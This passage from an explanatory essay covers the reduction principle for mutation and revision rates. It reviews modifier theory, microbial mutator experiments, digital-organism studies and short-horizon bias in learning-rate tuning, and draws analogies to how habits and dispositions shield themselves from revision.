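Weinreich and colleagues propose a broader theory that would cover many such cases. They treat modifiers as genes that control the amount of "biological noise", meaning random variation in what offspring inherit or in how they develop. Sources of noise include mutation, recombination and errors in passing on chemical marks on DNA. They argue that selection should often favour an intermediate amount of noise.

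The argument uses a model in which an organism has one measurable trait and its fitness falls with the square of the trait's distance from the best value. Noise scatters the offspring's traits around the parent's in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This lowers fitness by σ² on average, however far the parent is from the best value, so doubling σ quadruples the average loss.

But some offspring land closer to the best value than their parent. Among these offspring, the average gain first increases with noise and then levels off at two thirds of the fitness the parent was missing. Because losses accelerate as noise grows while gains slow down, Weinreich and colleagues infer that an intermediate amount of noise is best, and they expect that amount to depend on three things.

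- **The rate of environmental change.** A population that follows a steadily moving optimum lags further behind when the optimum moves faster. It then has more to gain from variation, so the best amount of noise should be higher. The argument does not carry over to every environment that changes in cycles.
- **How long the noise gene stays with its effects.** A gene that causes a useful change benefits only while the two are inherited together. If offspring do not resemble their parents at all in the affected trait, genes for high noise almost never succeed. Longer association helps, but probably not beyond the time a beneficial change needs to take over the population.
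- **Population size.** In a population at the optimum all noise is harmful, and larger populations should have less of it because selection can act on smaller differences. Away from the optimum, the direction can reverse. Selection disfavours noise in populations of moderate size but can favour it in very large ones, where rare beneficial changes arise often enough to matter.

In this scheme, the reduction principle describes a population close enough to the optimum that noise can do little to improve it. For dispositions, the second factor raises the question of whether discoveries stay with the people who experiment. Selection can favour a teacher's willingness to experiment if it passes to the same pupils as the resulting discoveries. But if everyone immediately copies the discoveries, experimenters suffer from their failed attempts and gain little advantage from the successful ones.

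So far the theory makes directional predictions but no numerical ones. Weinreich and colleagues have not calculated the best amount of noise, but plan to find it with simulations. Comparing average losses with the average gains of lucky offspring does not by itself show which gene would spread. The researchers also point out that the shape of the fitness curve matters. Far from the best value, fitness may level off at a low minimum, so that a step in the wrong direction lowers fitness only slightly and a step in the right direction raises it a lot. In that region selection would always favour more noise, until the population came close enough to the optimum for errors to reduce fitness substantially again.

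## Theory for shields that control only part of the change

People can forget a habit, copy it badly, argue themselves out of it or drop it under pressure. A shield against argument doesn't stop them from forgetting it. Modifier genes are often limited in a similar way. For example, a gene that alters recombination usually doesn't change the mutation rate.

Altenberg's dissertation lists models in which higher recombination can evolve even at equilibrium. All of them include another process, such as mutation, migration or self-fertilisation. He called this pattern the principle of partial control, which holds that if a modifier governs only some of the processes that alter a trait, selection may favour an increase in those processes.

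In 1983, Kent Holsinger and Feldman found an exception to the reduction principle in a model of organisms that always fertilise themselves. The fittest individuals carry two different variants of a gene, but self-fertilisation keeps producing offspring with two identical ones. Mutation restores some of the lost combinations, so the highest possible mutation rate evolves. A second process does not always create an exception, however, and studies of migration in the presence of mutation found none.

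### When change has no off switch

Under uniform scaling, with the matrix (1 − m)I + mP, a modifier that sets m to 0 stops all change.

When a shield controls only part of the change, the matrix often has the form (1 − m)A + mB, where A and B both contain chances of changing type. At m = 0, types still change according to A. Raising m replaces some of that change with change according to B, which may do less harm. Karlin's theorem does not cover this form, and in 2004 Altenberg listed it as an open problem to find the conditions under which growth falls as m rises.

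Altenberg gives rates for a small example, which can be retold with two habits of fitness 1 and 0.8. Each round, after selection, an outside influence disrupts the habits of 40% of people, and only one in ten of them ends up with the better habit. Then 10% of all people reconsider, and nine in ten of those choose the better habit.

The population settles with a third of people holding the better habit and a mean fitness of 0.867. Among 1,000 people, 386 hold it after selection, and disruption reduces them to 271. Of the 100 who then reconsider, 27 held the better habit before and 90 hold it afterwards, which brings the total back to 334. A new line that reconsiders twice as often has a growth factor of 1.029, and one that never reconsiders has a factor of 0.956.

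When reconsidering was the only source of change, it always lost to stubbornness, even with the same 90% accuracy. A tendency to reconsider slightly more often spreads if the accuracy of reconsidering exceeds the share of people who have the better habit at the time. Selection alone pushes that share above 90%, but a second process can lower it. In this example, disrupting 3% of people per round lowers the share to 88%, which is enough for the tendency to spread.

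The growth factor of a better habit that shields itself depends heavily on which process the shield blocks. Suppose a copy loses its shield whenever it is disrupted or reconsidered. If the shield blocks only reconsidering, 40% of copies are still lost each round, so the growth factor is 0.6/0.867, or 0.69. The factor is 1.04 if the shield blocks only disruption and 1.15 if it blocks both.

### Places that change under their occupants

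The biologists John McNamara and Sasha Dall published a model in 2011 in which organisms control whether they move but not whether the place where they live changes. There are many sites, half of them good and half bad. In the example used here, an organism leaves an average of 1.5 offspring at a good site and 0.5 at a bad one. Each offspring moves to a random site with probability m and otherwise stays. Each generation, every site has a fixed probability of switching between good and bad, independently of the others.

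In the matrix (1 − m)A + mB, A describes how sites switch under those who stay, and B describes the random draw for those who move. The table shows how fast a line grows per generation.

| Chance of moving | Sites switch with probability 0.1 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When sites rarely switch, the reduction principle holds. Offspring that stay at a good site usually find it still good, and 86% of a population that never moves lives at good sites. When sites switch nine times in ten, a good site usually turns bad just as the offspring take it over, so only 38% of a population that never moves lives at good sites, and moving at random is better.

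With two kinds of site, this exception is the reduction principle applied to total change. Total change is the chance that an offspring lives at a different kind of site from its parent, which is (1 − m) times the switching probability, plus m/2. Moving raises it from 0.1 to 0.5 in the first column but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 in the last. In both cases the line with less total change grows faster.

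The threshold depends on how long sites stay the same. A site that switches with probability 0.1 stays the same for ten generations on average, and one that switches with probability 0.9 does so for 1.11. Selection favours moving when the reciprocals of the two mean durations add up to more than 1. The sum is 0.2 in the first column, exactly 1 in the second and 1.8 in the third. One passage of Altenberg's paper on the model reverses this inequality, but the paper's theorems match the table.

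Altenberg extended the analysis to any number of kinds of site, provided that sites do not tend to cycle through the kinds in one direction. If every site is more likely than not to stay as it is, selection favours moving less. His condition for selection to favour moving more requires sites to change almost every generation. The average time a site stays the same kind (a harmonic mean) must be below 1.5 generations with three kinds of site, and below 1.11 with ten. Cases between these two conditions remain unsolved.

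Rapid change alone does not give moving an advantage. Altenberg also proved that moving never gains an advantage if all kinds of site last equally long on average and a changing site's next state does not depend on its present one. For moving to gain an advantage, good sites must also tend to turn bad. This could happen in a market if every profitable pitch attracted so many imitators that it failed the following year. Traders' children would then do better to choose a pitch at random than to keep their parents'.

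### Giving way only when things go badly

Organisms might also leave only one kind of site. With a switching probability of 0.1, a line that leaves only bad sites grows by a factor of 1.383 per generation, compared with 1.358 for a line that never moves. With a switching probability of 0.9, a line grows fastest if it leaves only good sites, by a factor of 1.078. Altenberg proved that, unless movement makes no difference, there is always at least one kind of site from which more movement increases growth and at least one from which less movement does.

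The advantage depends on judging sites correctly. If sites switch with probability 0.1 and organisms mistake one kind for the other more than about 5% of the time, never moving is better than leaving sites that seem bad. Most of the population lives at good sites, so even a low error rate makes many organisms leave good sites by mistake. McNamara and Dall concluded that organisms should often ignore signs of how good their site is. Altenberg replied that a slight drop in the error rate can reverse this, so the outcome depends on what a species can perceive and which new behaviours it can produce.

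Altenberg compares movement of this kind to mutation that occurs more often where it is useful. A shield on a disposition could likewise give way only when the disposition was failing. This would give it an advantage over a complete shield, but where most holders are doing well, false alarms could easily cancel that advantage.

### Protecting one trait and exposing others

In 1984 Altenberg suspected that a modifier acting on only a few genes might count as partial control, because the other genes would keep changing. His later analysis of many genes ruled this out for mutation under fairly broad conditions. In the example with two habits, disruption and reconsidering act on the same trait. If they acted on different traits, selection would again favour less of both. Altenberg makes what he calls a wild conjecture that separating processes in this way always restores the reduction principle.

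A modifier in this analysis can change each gene's mutation rate separately. A line grows more slowly if any rate rises, but a cut in one rate can make up for an increase in another. The combinations of rates at which a line grows exactly as fast as the residents therefore form a surface, or a curve if there are only two genes, and new sets of rates that fall below it survive.

Suppose each person has two habits, say one for fishing and one for keeping accounts. Each habit has a better version with fitness 1 and a worse one with fitness 0.8, and a person's fitness is the product of the fitnesses of their two habits. Residents switch versions of each habit with probability 0.05 per round, in either direction. The table gives points on the curve.

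| New revision rate for fishing | Revision rate for accounts below which the modifier spreads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.162 |
| 0.01 | 0.121 |
| 0.03 | 0.075 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | 0.034 |

A modifier that fully protects fishing from revision can therefore spread even if it triples the revision rate for accounts and raises the sum of the two rates from 0.10 to 0.15.

A shield can allow much more revision of the exposed habit if that habit matters less to fitness. If the versions of the accounting habit differ in fitness by only 2%, cutting the revision rate of fishing from 5% to 4.8% makes up for raising the revision rate of accounting to almost one half, where the choice of version is almost random. If a trait has no effect on fitness, nothing limits its revision rate. Altenberg suggests that such traits could become a "dumping ground" for changes that a modifier diverts from more important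 traits.

He finds a possible example in *E. coli*. Single strands of its DNA can fold and pair with themselves, which reduces mutation, and these folds are unusually common in heavily used genes. If two stretches of DNA competed to pair with the same third stretch, selection should favour protecting the one whose mutations cause the greater load.

A disposition could do something similar by diverting revision onto other dispositions that compete with it for control of the same person's behaviour. For example, people might respond to criticism by changing something, but have a fishing habit that includes the belief that the fault must lie elsewhere. If the better fishing habit shields itself completely in this way, it faces the same limit as the modifier in the first row of the table. It spreads as long as the revision of accounts stays below 0.162 despite the diverted criticism. The limit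 would be looser if pupils learned fishing and accounts from different teachers.

Diverting revision onto rivals held by other people, by contrast, can help an established disposition take over, but it cannot help a rare one invade. In the population of A and a with a revision rate of 0.05, a perfectly shielded disposition S with a fitness of 0.94 has a growth factor of 0.94/0.95 while it is rare, so it declines. Holders of S might sow doubt among everyone else, raising the revision rate of A by a tenth of S's share. This makes almost no difference while S is rare. But if S somehow exceeds 10% of the population, the revision rate of A passes 0.06, and S starts to gain on A.

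Altenberg's proof assumes no recombination, independent mutation at each gene and mutation rates below one half. It also requires that, without selection, mutations between any two variants would balance out in both directions. He expects this last condition to be only a mathematical convenience. An earlier study of recombination, which assumed very weak selection, supports the general pattern. It found that a modifier spreads if it lowers a weighted sum of recombination rates, even if some of them rise.

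### Changes that do not scale together

The limit of one half matters. Mintz and Fu looked for cases in which constant selection alone favours a higher mutation rate, and found some in several models. All of these models depart from uniform scaling.

In the simplest model, a type is a string of two letters, each 0 or 1, and each letter flips independently with probability u. Exactly one letter changes with probability 2u(1 − u), and both change with probability u². Raising u therefore does not multiply all chances of change by the same factor. When u is above one half, raising it further makes single changes rarer and double changes more common.

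Suppose that 00 has a fitness of 1 and the other three strings have 0.8. A line's growth falls from 1 at u = 0 to 0.85 at u = 0.5, hardly changes until u is about 0.8, and then climbs to 0.894 at u = 1. When every letter flips, 00 produces only 11 and 11 produces only 00, so the line has the best type every second generation. Mintz and Fu found that, for a fitness pattern of this shape, higher rates gain an advantage only above about three quarters. This advantage disappears if a mutating letter can also come out unchanged, because a rate of 1 then makes each letter random instead of reversing it.

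Mintz and Fu also modelled traits that vary along a scale, such as body weight, where the "mutation rate" is how widely offspring scatter around their parent. If the fittest types are at the two ends of the scale, moderate scatter concentrates the population in the middle, and wider scatter spreads it back towards the ends. In one example, once scatter exceeds about 0.4 of the scale, selection favours wider scatter.

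A few exceptions occur at low rates. If fitness has many evenly spaced peaks and the scale is circular, scattering offspring just far enough to reach the next peak can do better than scattering them slightly less. Mintz and Fu argue that moving the peaks closer together would make this favoured width arbitrarily small. But the effect occurs only when offspring scatter evenly up to a sharp limit, and it vanishes when their scatter follows a bell curve. A different fitness pattern produced a low favoured rate with a bell curve, but that rate shifted when the researchers divided the scale more finely, so it may partly reflect their method of calculation.

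In all these models, growth was highest at the rates closest to zero. The exceptions are therefore mostly cases where populations that already change a great deal get stuck at high rates. If pupils reversed nearly everything their teachers did, selection might favour reversing it even more reliably, since the habits of their teachers' teachers would then return intact. Selection in most of these models would favour more faithful copying if pupils already copied moderately well.

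## Experiments and observations on the mutation rates of microbes

Bacteria are well suited to testing the reduction principle because they are mostly asexual, which keeps linkage complete, and because researchers can measure their mutation rates. Researchers can count how often cells become resistant to an antibiotic such as streptomycin, or count changes in the DNA that leave the proteins unchanged and therefore hardly affect fitness.

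Microbes with raised mutation rates, called mutators, appear regularly, usually because a mutation has disabled a gene for repairing or checking DNA. Selection should remove them from a population at equilibrium, but in many experiments they take over.

### Competition between a mutator and a normal strain

In *Competition Between High and Low Mutating Strains of Escherichia coli*, Chao and Cox (1983) grew two nearly identical strains together, one of which mutated more often because it had a defective repair gene, *mutT*. They used chemostats, vessels that receive fresh nutrients and lose old culture at a constant rate, each holding about 12 billion cells. Mutators had won earlier competitions of this kind, but nobody knew whether the defective gene simply made cells grow faster.

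The starting ratio of mutators to normal cells varied across 11 chemostats, from about equal numbers to one in a million. In the seven that started with more than 7 mutators per 100,000 normal cells, the ratio barely changed for about 60 generations. The mutators then gained on the normal cells at a rate of about 0.16 per generation. In the other four, the ratio held for about 85 generations, and then the normal cells gained at the same rate.

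A direct growth advantage from *mutT* would have shown from the start. Chao and Cox estimated the gene's direct effect at −0.0024 per generation, too close to zero for their methods to detect. The mutators won by hitchhiking, meaning that a mutation that suited the chemostat arose in a mutator cell and the defective *mutT* gene spread with it as the cell's descendants multiplied.

Chao and Cox calculated from the length of the lag that about one in 300,000 mutator cells already had such a mutation at the start, compared with one in 50 million normal cells. A chemostat with far fewer than 300,000 mutators would probably contain no improved mutator, so an improved normal cell would take over. Both strains advanced equally fast once they had an improvement, which suggests that the mutators acquired the same improvements more often rather than better ones.

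Later competitions with a different defective gene had the same outcome. In *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli*, mutators and the normal strain started in equal numbers in four cultures, and within about 200 generations the mutators had reduced the normal strain to less than 0.1% of each culture.

### Why rare mutators usually fail

Many biologists concluded from chemostat experiments that selection favours mutators only above a certain frequency. Raynes and Weinreich (2019), in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, tested this by simulating populations of 10 million cells in which mutators mutated 100 times as fast as the others. A single mutator took over with a probability of 0.00056, compared with one in 10 million for a neutral variant.

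The table applies their formula to larger starting numbers.

| Mutators at the start | Chance that mutators take over | Chance for a neutral variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056% | 0.00001% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

Each mutator has the same chance of founding the winning line, however many other mutators there are. But someone who ran one culture for each starting number would probably see mutators lose at 100 and win at 10,000, and might infer a threshold between them. In the simulations, an ordinary beneficial mutation produced the same false appearance of a threshold.

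Population size and the supply of mutations affect whether selection favours mutators. In the simulations, the average frequency of mutators first fell, because harmful mutations are more common than beneficial ones, and later rose. In a small population, a mutator line often disappears before it produces a beneficial mutation. Similarly, if a rare habit of experimenting dies out in one village, that is weak evidence that selection works against the habit.

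### Mutators that arose on their own

Chao and Cox added mutators to their chemostats, but in 1997 Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski reported mutators that had evolved on their own in Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli*. Three of the 12 populations reached about 100 times the ancestral mutation rate within 8,500 generations, according to *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate* (Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2026). By 50,000 generations, six populations had mutators.

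*Changing Mutation Rates*, on the LTEE website, explains how this could happen even though mutators are at a disadvantage. The ancestor acquires about 0.0005 point mutations per genome per generation. A hundredfold increase raises this to 0.05, so most offspring of a mutator still have no new mutation. Only some mutations are harmful, so the mutator's disadvantage is about 1%.

Without beneficial mutations, the reduction principle would describe the outcome well. A new mutator line would shrink by half about every 69 generations. But mutators would persist at 0.01% to 0.1% of the population, because cells keep losing repair genes at a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 per generation.

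However, the populations were still adapting. If mutators make up 0.05% of the cells and each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next mutation that takes over, there is about a 5% chance that a mutator will produce that mutation. After 14 takeovers, the chance that at least one came from a mutator is just over half. Once mutators are common, they are hard to displace because nearly every further beneficial mutation arises in a mutator.

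### The later fall in mutation rates

The advantage of a high mutation rate fades as fewer beneficial mutations remain. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension* (Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues, 2013) traces this in one of Lenski's populations by comparing genome sequences. A mutation in *mutT* had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Two separate lines then acquired mutations in another repair gene, *mutY*, that cut the raised rate by 40% to 60%, and both spread. Lafond and colleagues date the *mutT* mutation to about generation 25,000 and the *mutY* mutations to the next 10,000 generations.

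According to the LTEE account's estimates, halving the mutation rate also halved the disadvantage, from about 1% to 0.5%. A new line with the lower rate would then grow by a factor of 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, per generation relative to the old line. Starting at one ten-thousandth the size of the old line, it would need about 1,830 generations to match it, which is well within the observed period.

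This fall is better evidence for the reduction principle than the earlier rise, which shows only that the principle can fail away from equilibrium. But the population had not reached equilibrium when the rate fell. At equilibrium, a return to the ancestral rate would have been twice as advantageous as the partial cut. According to the LTEE account, the population was still adapting, and a line with half the mutator's rate produces about 50 times as many beneficial mutations as one with the ancestral rate. Partial cuts may also have spread because they arose more easily, since few mutations can restore a broken gene exactly.

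Mutation rates also fell in other experiments. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that the mutation rates of *E. coli* evolving in ethanol fell quickly while the ethanol concentration stayed constant. The researchers looked for reversals of the original mutator mutations and found none, so other mutations had probably compensated for them. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) engineered strains with four mutation rates and let them evolve for 3,000 generations. Moderately raised rates sped up adaptation, but some populations with the highest rate adapted less well, and their mutation rates dropped sharply.

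Mutators also become more common in a more natural setting, the mouse gut. *Costs and Benefits of High Mutation Rates* (Giraud et al., 2001) reports that mutator *E. coli* colonising the guts of mice had an advantage at first because they adapted faster, but lost it once the bacteria had adapted. Meanwhile, the mutators accumulated mutations that were harmless in the gut but often harmful elsewhere, and they competed less well when they moved to new mice. People who constantly revise their habits might similarly lose skills they do not currently need.

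Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020), in *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, found that mutation rates can take a very long time to fall. In their mice, lines with up to 1,000 times the normal mutation rate coexisted with others for more than 1,000 generations. Some lines had 4 mutations and others more than 600. The pattern suggested that a typical harmful mutation reduced fitness by no more than 0.0001 per generation.

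How harmful each mutation is does not affect the load at equilibrium, but it does affect how long the load takes to build up. If each mutation reduces fitness by s, a new mutator's disadvantage after t generations is a fraction 1 − (1 − s)^t of its final value. The disadvantage reaches 90% of that value in 22 generations if s = 0.1, but less than 10% after 1,000 generations if s = 0.0001. A readiness to revise could therefore last a long time if bad revisions do only slight damage, even where a more faithful disposition would eventually replace it.

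### When many improvements compete

In a large population, several beneficial mutations can spread at once in different lines. Without sex, these lines cannot combine their improvements, so they compete. Biologists call this competition clonal interference. Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, worked out how clonal interference affects modifiers.

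The supplement to *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations* starts from the mean fitness principle for an infinite asexual population, in which the line with the higher settled average fitness wins. This older theory leaves out the possibility that a beneficial mutation dies out by chance, as often happens because it starts in a single cell, and the possibility that a line may take over long before its average fitness has settled.

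In a small population, improvements take over one at a time. Raising the supply of beneficial mutations tenfold then makes a modifier at most about ten times as likely to take over as a neutral variant. Clonal interference makes the effect much stronger, because a line must usually add several further improvements before it wins. The chance relative to a neutral variant is then roughly

(new supply / old supply)^(x/s),

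where s is the fitness gain from a typical successful mutation and x is the lead of the fittest individuals over the average. If s is 1% and x is 3%, a tenfold increase in supply makes a modifier about 1,000 times as likely to take over. By the same formula, a shield that cut the supply to a tenth would have about a thousandth of a neutral variant's chance.

A modifier can also change how much each beneficial mutation raises fitness. Ferrare and Good found that even a fractional increase in this benefit can be as valuable as a typical beneficial mutation, whereas the mutation rate would have to rise by orders of magnitude to have the same effect. They illustrate the importance of future gains with two strains from Lenski's experiment. One was about 4% less fit but adapted faster, and in 20 repeated runs it consistently overtook the other after about 900 generations. For dispositions, this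 suggests that a line may gain more from better revisions than from more frequent ones.

A variant that allows no further beneficial mutations, which Ferrare and Good call an evolutionary dead end, can still take over if it has a direct advantage of about 0.4x, or 1.2% in the example above. In small populations, a much smaller advantage is enough, because the dead end may take over before the next beneficial mutation appears.

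Preventing strongly harmful mutations counts towards this advantage. In normal *E. coli* the benefit would be tiny, because point mutations reduce fitness by only about 0.01%, according to the estimate in the LTEE account. Customs may change far more often. If 2% of a custom's holders switched to something much worse each round, a shield that prevented this would have an advantage above the 1.2% threshold, even if it also stopped all future improvement.

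### Why rates do not fall to zero

Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis holds that mutation rates in any finite population eventually stop falling, because each further reduction brings a smaller advantage, until selection can no longer overcome genetic drift. Drift is the random change in the frequencies of variants, and it is stronger in smaller populations. Lafond and colleagues give the usual threshold, which is that selection can overcome drift only if a variant's advantage exceeds about 1/(2N). Here N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift.

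Without recombination, a variant's advantage is the number of harmful mutations it prevents per generation. If N is one million, a new variant must prevent at least one harmful mutation per two million offspring. The hypothesis also assumes that most mutations affecting repair make it worse, since there are more ways to break a gene than to improve it. The mutation rate settles where the upward pressure from these mutations balances the remaining selection for a lower rate.

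Lafond and colleagues also simulated populations of 2,000 in which a new variant prevented 0.005 harmful mutations per generation, an advantage well above the barrier. In theory, such a variant has only about a 1% chance of taking over an asexual population. The chance was 6.4 times lower in fully sexual populations.

The hypothesis predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger effective populations. Rates per DNA site per generation range from 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ in humans to 7.6 × 10⁻¹² in the single-celled *Tetrahymena thermophila*, and many comparisons across species show the predicted pattern. A study of 55 vertebrates found the same pattern, even after accounting for shared ancestry, but mutation rates were also higher in the species with longer generations. Lafond and colleagues report that Weinstein and Roy (2026) separated these influences statistically and found that generation time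 affected both population size and mutation rate, while population size had no separate effect on mutation rate.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Budding yeast usually has two copies of each chromosome and mutates less with two copies than with one. Fission yeast, which usually has one copy, mutates less with one. Both results fit the hypothesis, because selection should act most strongly on the repair machinery when the cell has its usual number of copies. Under the hypothesis, asexual organisms should also have lower rates than sexual ones if population size and the harm from each mutation are the same, but asexual lines of the water flea *Daphnia pulex* have about twice the rate of lines that sometimes reproduce sexually. Lafond and colleagues suggest that asexual reproduction may strengthen drift enough to cancel the benefit of linkage, and that hitchhiking mutators may also raise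 the rate.

Accurate copying may also reduce fitness directly, because repair takes energy and checking for errors takes time. A shield can spread only if its direct harm to fitness is smaller than the load it removes, so even slight harm could stop mutation rates from falling further. In *E. coli* with a load of 0.01%, a perfect repair system would fail to spread if it slowed growth by more than 0.01%. No experiment like Chao and Cox's could detect so small a difference.

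So far, the evidence that more accurate copying has disadvantages comes mainly from RNA viruses. Among eight variants of vesicular stomatitis virus, more accurate copying was associated with lower fitness, and in HIV, the enzyme that copies the virus's RNA into DNA showed a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Such disadvantages could also produce a correlation between population size and mutation rate, so the correlation cannot establish which explanation is right.

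Either limit could apply to dispositions. In a community with an effective size of 50 teachers, the drift threshold is about 1% per round, so a shield that prevented less loss than that would spread or disappear mostly by luck. Whether revision rates would also drift upwards depends on whether shields break more easily than they form, which can't be inferred from bacterial repair genes.

### Modifiers that survive the changes they cause

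A general willingness to reconsider could spread as mutators do, by hitchhiking with the better habits it helps people find. But a disposition that makes only itself easy to revise cannot spread this way, because any improvement it leads to replaces it. The success of mutators is therefore little evidence about dispositions of that kind.

A perfectly shielded disposition can still fail in a population that is improving, because mean fitness keeps rising while the disposition's fitness stays the same. Suppose it starts 5% above the average. If a rival line then gains a 16% improvement and takes over, the disposition's growth factor falls from 1.05 to 1.05/1.16, or 0.91, even though the shield works as well as before.

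The nearest microbial counterpart to a disposition that changes its own revision rate comes from an experiment that favoured more change. *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes how researchers made lines of bacteria switch repeatedly between two states over three years. They replaced lines that failed to switch with copies of successful ones. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, one line of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolved a short repeated DNA sequence inside a regulatory gene. The repeat made that gene mutate very easily, and the mutations were reversible.

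Here the modifier was part of the gene it affected, but it survived because the changes could be undone. Many revisions of a disposition are not so readily undone. For example, someone who abandons a custom of never questioning customs may have no tendency to return to it. The experimenters also set the rule that rewarded switching, so the result does not show how often ordinary conditions would reward it.

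Bacterial data do not show how many useful revisions people or programs still have to find, and that number largely determines whether a shield helps or hurts. The experiments also do not include revisions aimed at improvement, or lines that copy improvements from each other. Lecture slides by Sniegowski (2017) list further limits that matter even for biology, including the experiments' short duration, constant surroundings, and lack of other species that evolve in response.

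## Experiments with evolving programs and trained networks

A researcher working with evolving programs can set every mutation rate exactly, repeat the same history many times, and let each program pass on its own rate. In Avida, software built for such experiments, short programs copy themselves, mutate, and compete for space and computing time.

### Digital organisms that inherit their mutation rate

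In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), Clune, Misevic and colleagues began each run with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions. The programs could already copy themselves, and each new logic function that a descendant evolved doubled its running speed. Reproduction was asexual, so linkage was complete.

The researchers first looked for the best fixed mutation rate. They tried 15 rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each rate. Populations adapted furthest at about 4.6 mutations, a rate at which fewer than one offspring in 100 is an exact copy of its parent.

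They then let the rate evolve by giving each program its own rate and slightly altering it in half of all offspring. Rates ended far below 4.6 wherever they started:

| Mutation rate | Typical final fitness relative to the ancestor |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 | about 300 trillion |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | about 40,000 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | about 17 |

Populations that started with a rate of 10 passed through the best rate as their rate fell. Those that started at 0.001 raised their rate for a while, but it stayed more than a hundredfold below the best rate.

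Clune and colleagues ran direct contests between programs with a mutation rate of 4.6 and otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations. Programs with rates of 1 and 2.2 also won all their contests against the "best" rate, within 800 generations.

These experiments meet most of the conditions for the reduction principle. The programs differed in mutation rate, their offspring inherited those rates, and the resulting mutations raised or lowered their fitness. But the populations were not at equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because there were always more logic functions left to evolve.

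To find out why selection still favoured low mutation rates, the researchers built a simpler world. Each program had ten instructions, either A or B, and its fitness depended only on the number of B's. Every 300 generations the environment switched between favouring few B's and favouring many. When every step between these states improved fitness, mutation rates evolved close to the best long-term value. The researchers then made intermediate numbers of B's unfit, creating a "valley" that a lineage had to cross. A narrow valley made little difference, but as valleys widened, the best long-term rate rose and the rate that evolved fell to a small fraction of it.

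So a population can behave as if it were at equilibrium while much better types exist, provided that nearly all the changes within its reach are harmful. The effect also reinforces itself, because a lower mutation rate delays the next improvement, which gives still lower rates more time to spread.

Clune and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the wait to cross the valley. In a world with a wide valley, a line with the best mutation rate, 0.24, competed against a line with a rate of 0.06. The slower-mutating line took over in 24 of 250 contests. When a single member of the faster line started on the far side, so that the line did not have to cross, the slower line never took over. Faithful copying could spread for a similar reason in a community whose customs fit together so closely that changing any one would make things worse, even if changing several at once would help everyone.

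In one variation, the mutation rate also applied to itself, so programs with low rates rarely changed them. Clune and colleagues report that rates again ended too low, but do not give the figures. This variation came closer than any of their other runs to a self-shielding disposition, but the rate protected the whole program, and no logic function protected only its own instructions.

### Steps that shrink too early

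Engineers use evolution to solve problems too, by mutating candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. Many of these methods adjust the size of their own mutations. Under Rechenberg's one-fifth rule, for example, the program makes larger mutations if more than a fifth of recent ones were improvements, and smaller mutations otherwise.

Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, proved that a search with a rule of this kind can remain stuck forever at a local optimum, a point better than everything near it but not the best overall. Almost every mutation there fails, and each failure shortens the next step. The chance of jumping to a better point therefore shrinks so fast that even infinitely many attempts may not succeed.

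Suppose the steps start at a typical length of 1, and the only better region lies between 10 and 11 units away in one direction. If steps follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces many very long jumps, the first attempt has about a 0.3% chance of landing there. If each failure shortens the steps by 10%, the chance of ever landing there is only about 3%. If the step length stayed constant, the search would be certain to land there eventually, after about 350 attempts on average.

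Rudolph suggested shortening the steps much more slowly, or adding occasional jumps whose size never shrinks.

In Rudolph's proof, a fixed rule shortens the steps. Candidates do not inherit different step sizes, so selection cannot act on step size. In Hans-Paul Schwefel's version of the method, each candidate has its own heritable step size, and selection adjusts it. Rudolph expected his result to extend to other versions but did not prove it. The proof therefore shows that a search can permanently lose its capacity for change, but gives no evidence that selection would cause the loss.

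### Learning rates tuned over short horizons

A neural network's learning rate sets how far each training step moves its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Some researchers have tried to choose the learning rate automatically by measuring how well a network performs after a limited number of further steps. Wu, Ren and colleagues found in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) that this method produces rates far too low for long training.

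Their simplest case has one weight, whose best value is 0. At each step, the learner sees a noisy estimate of that value with variance σ² and moves part of the way towards it. If A is the average squared distance between the weight and its best value, the best learning rate for the next step (in suitable units) is

A/(A + σ²).

With σ² = 1, this gives 0.9 when A is 9, but only 0.09 when A is 0.1. Large corrections mostly help when the weight is far from the target, but mostly add noise when it is close, so smaller ones are better there. This reasoning resembles the reduction principle's. With a single weight, the short-sighted choice is also best in the long run.

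This stops being true when many weights share one learning rate and some affect the error much more than others. A lower rate immediately reduces the noise in the sensitive weights, but it also halts progress in the less sensitive ones, which may still be far from their best values. In a test with 1,000 dimensions and 250 steps, choosing the best rate for the next step each time left an average loss (a measure of error) of 63.86, compared with 4.25 for a schedule tuned for the whole run. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, a schedule tuned for the first 100 steps left a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as one tuned for all 20,000.

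The bias requires both noise and unequal sensitivity. Without noise, or with equally sensitive weights, the short-sighted schedule was as good as any.

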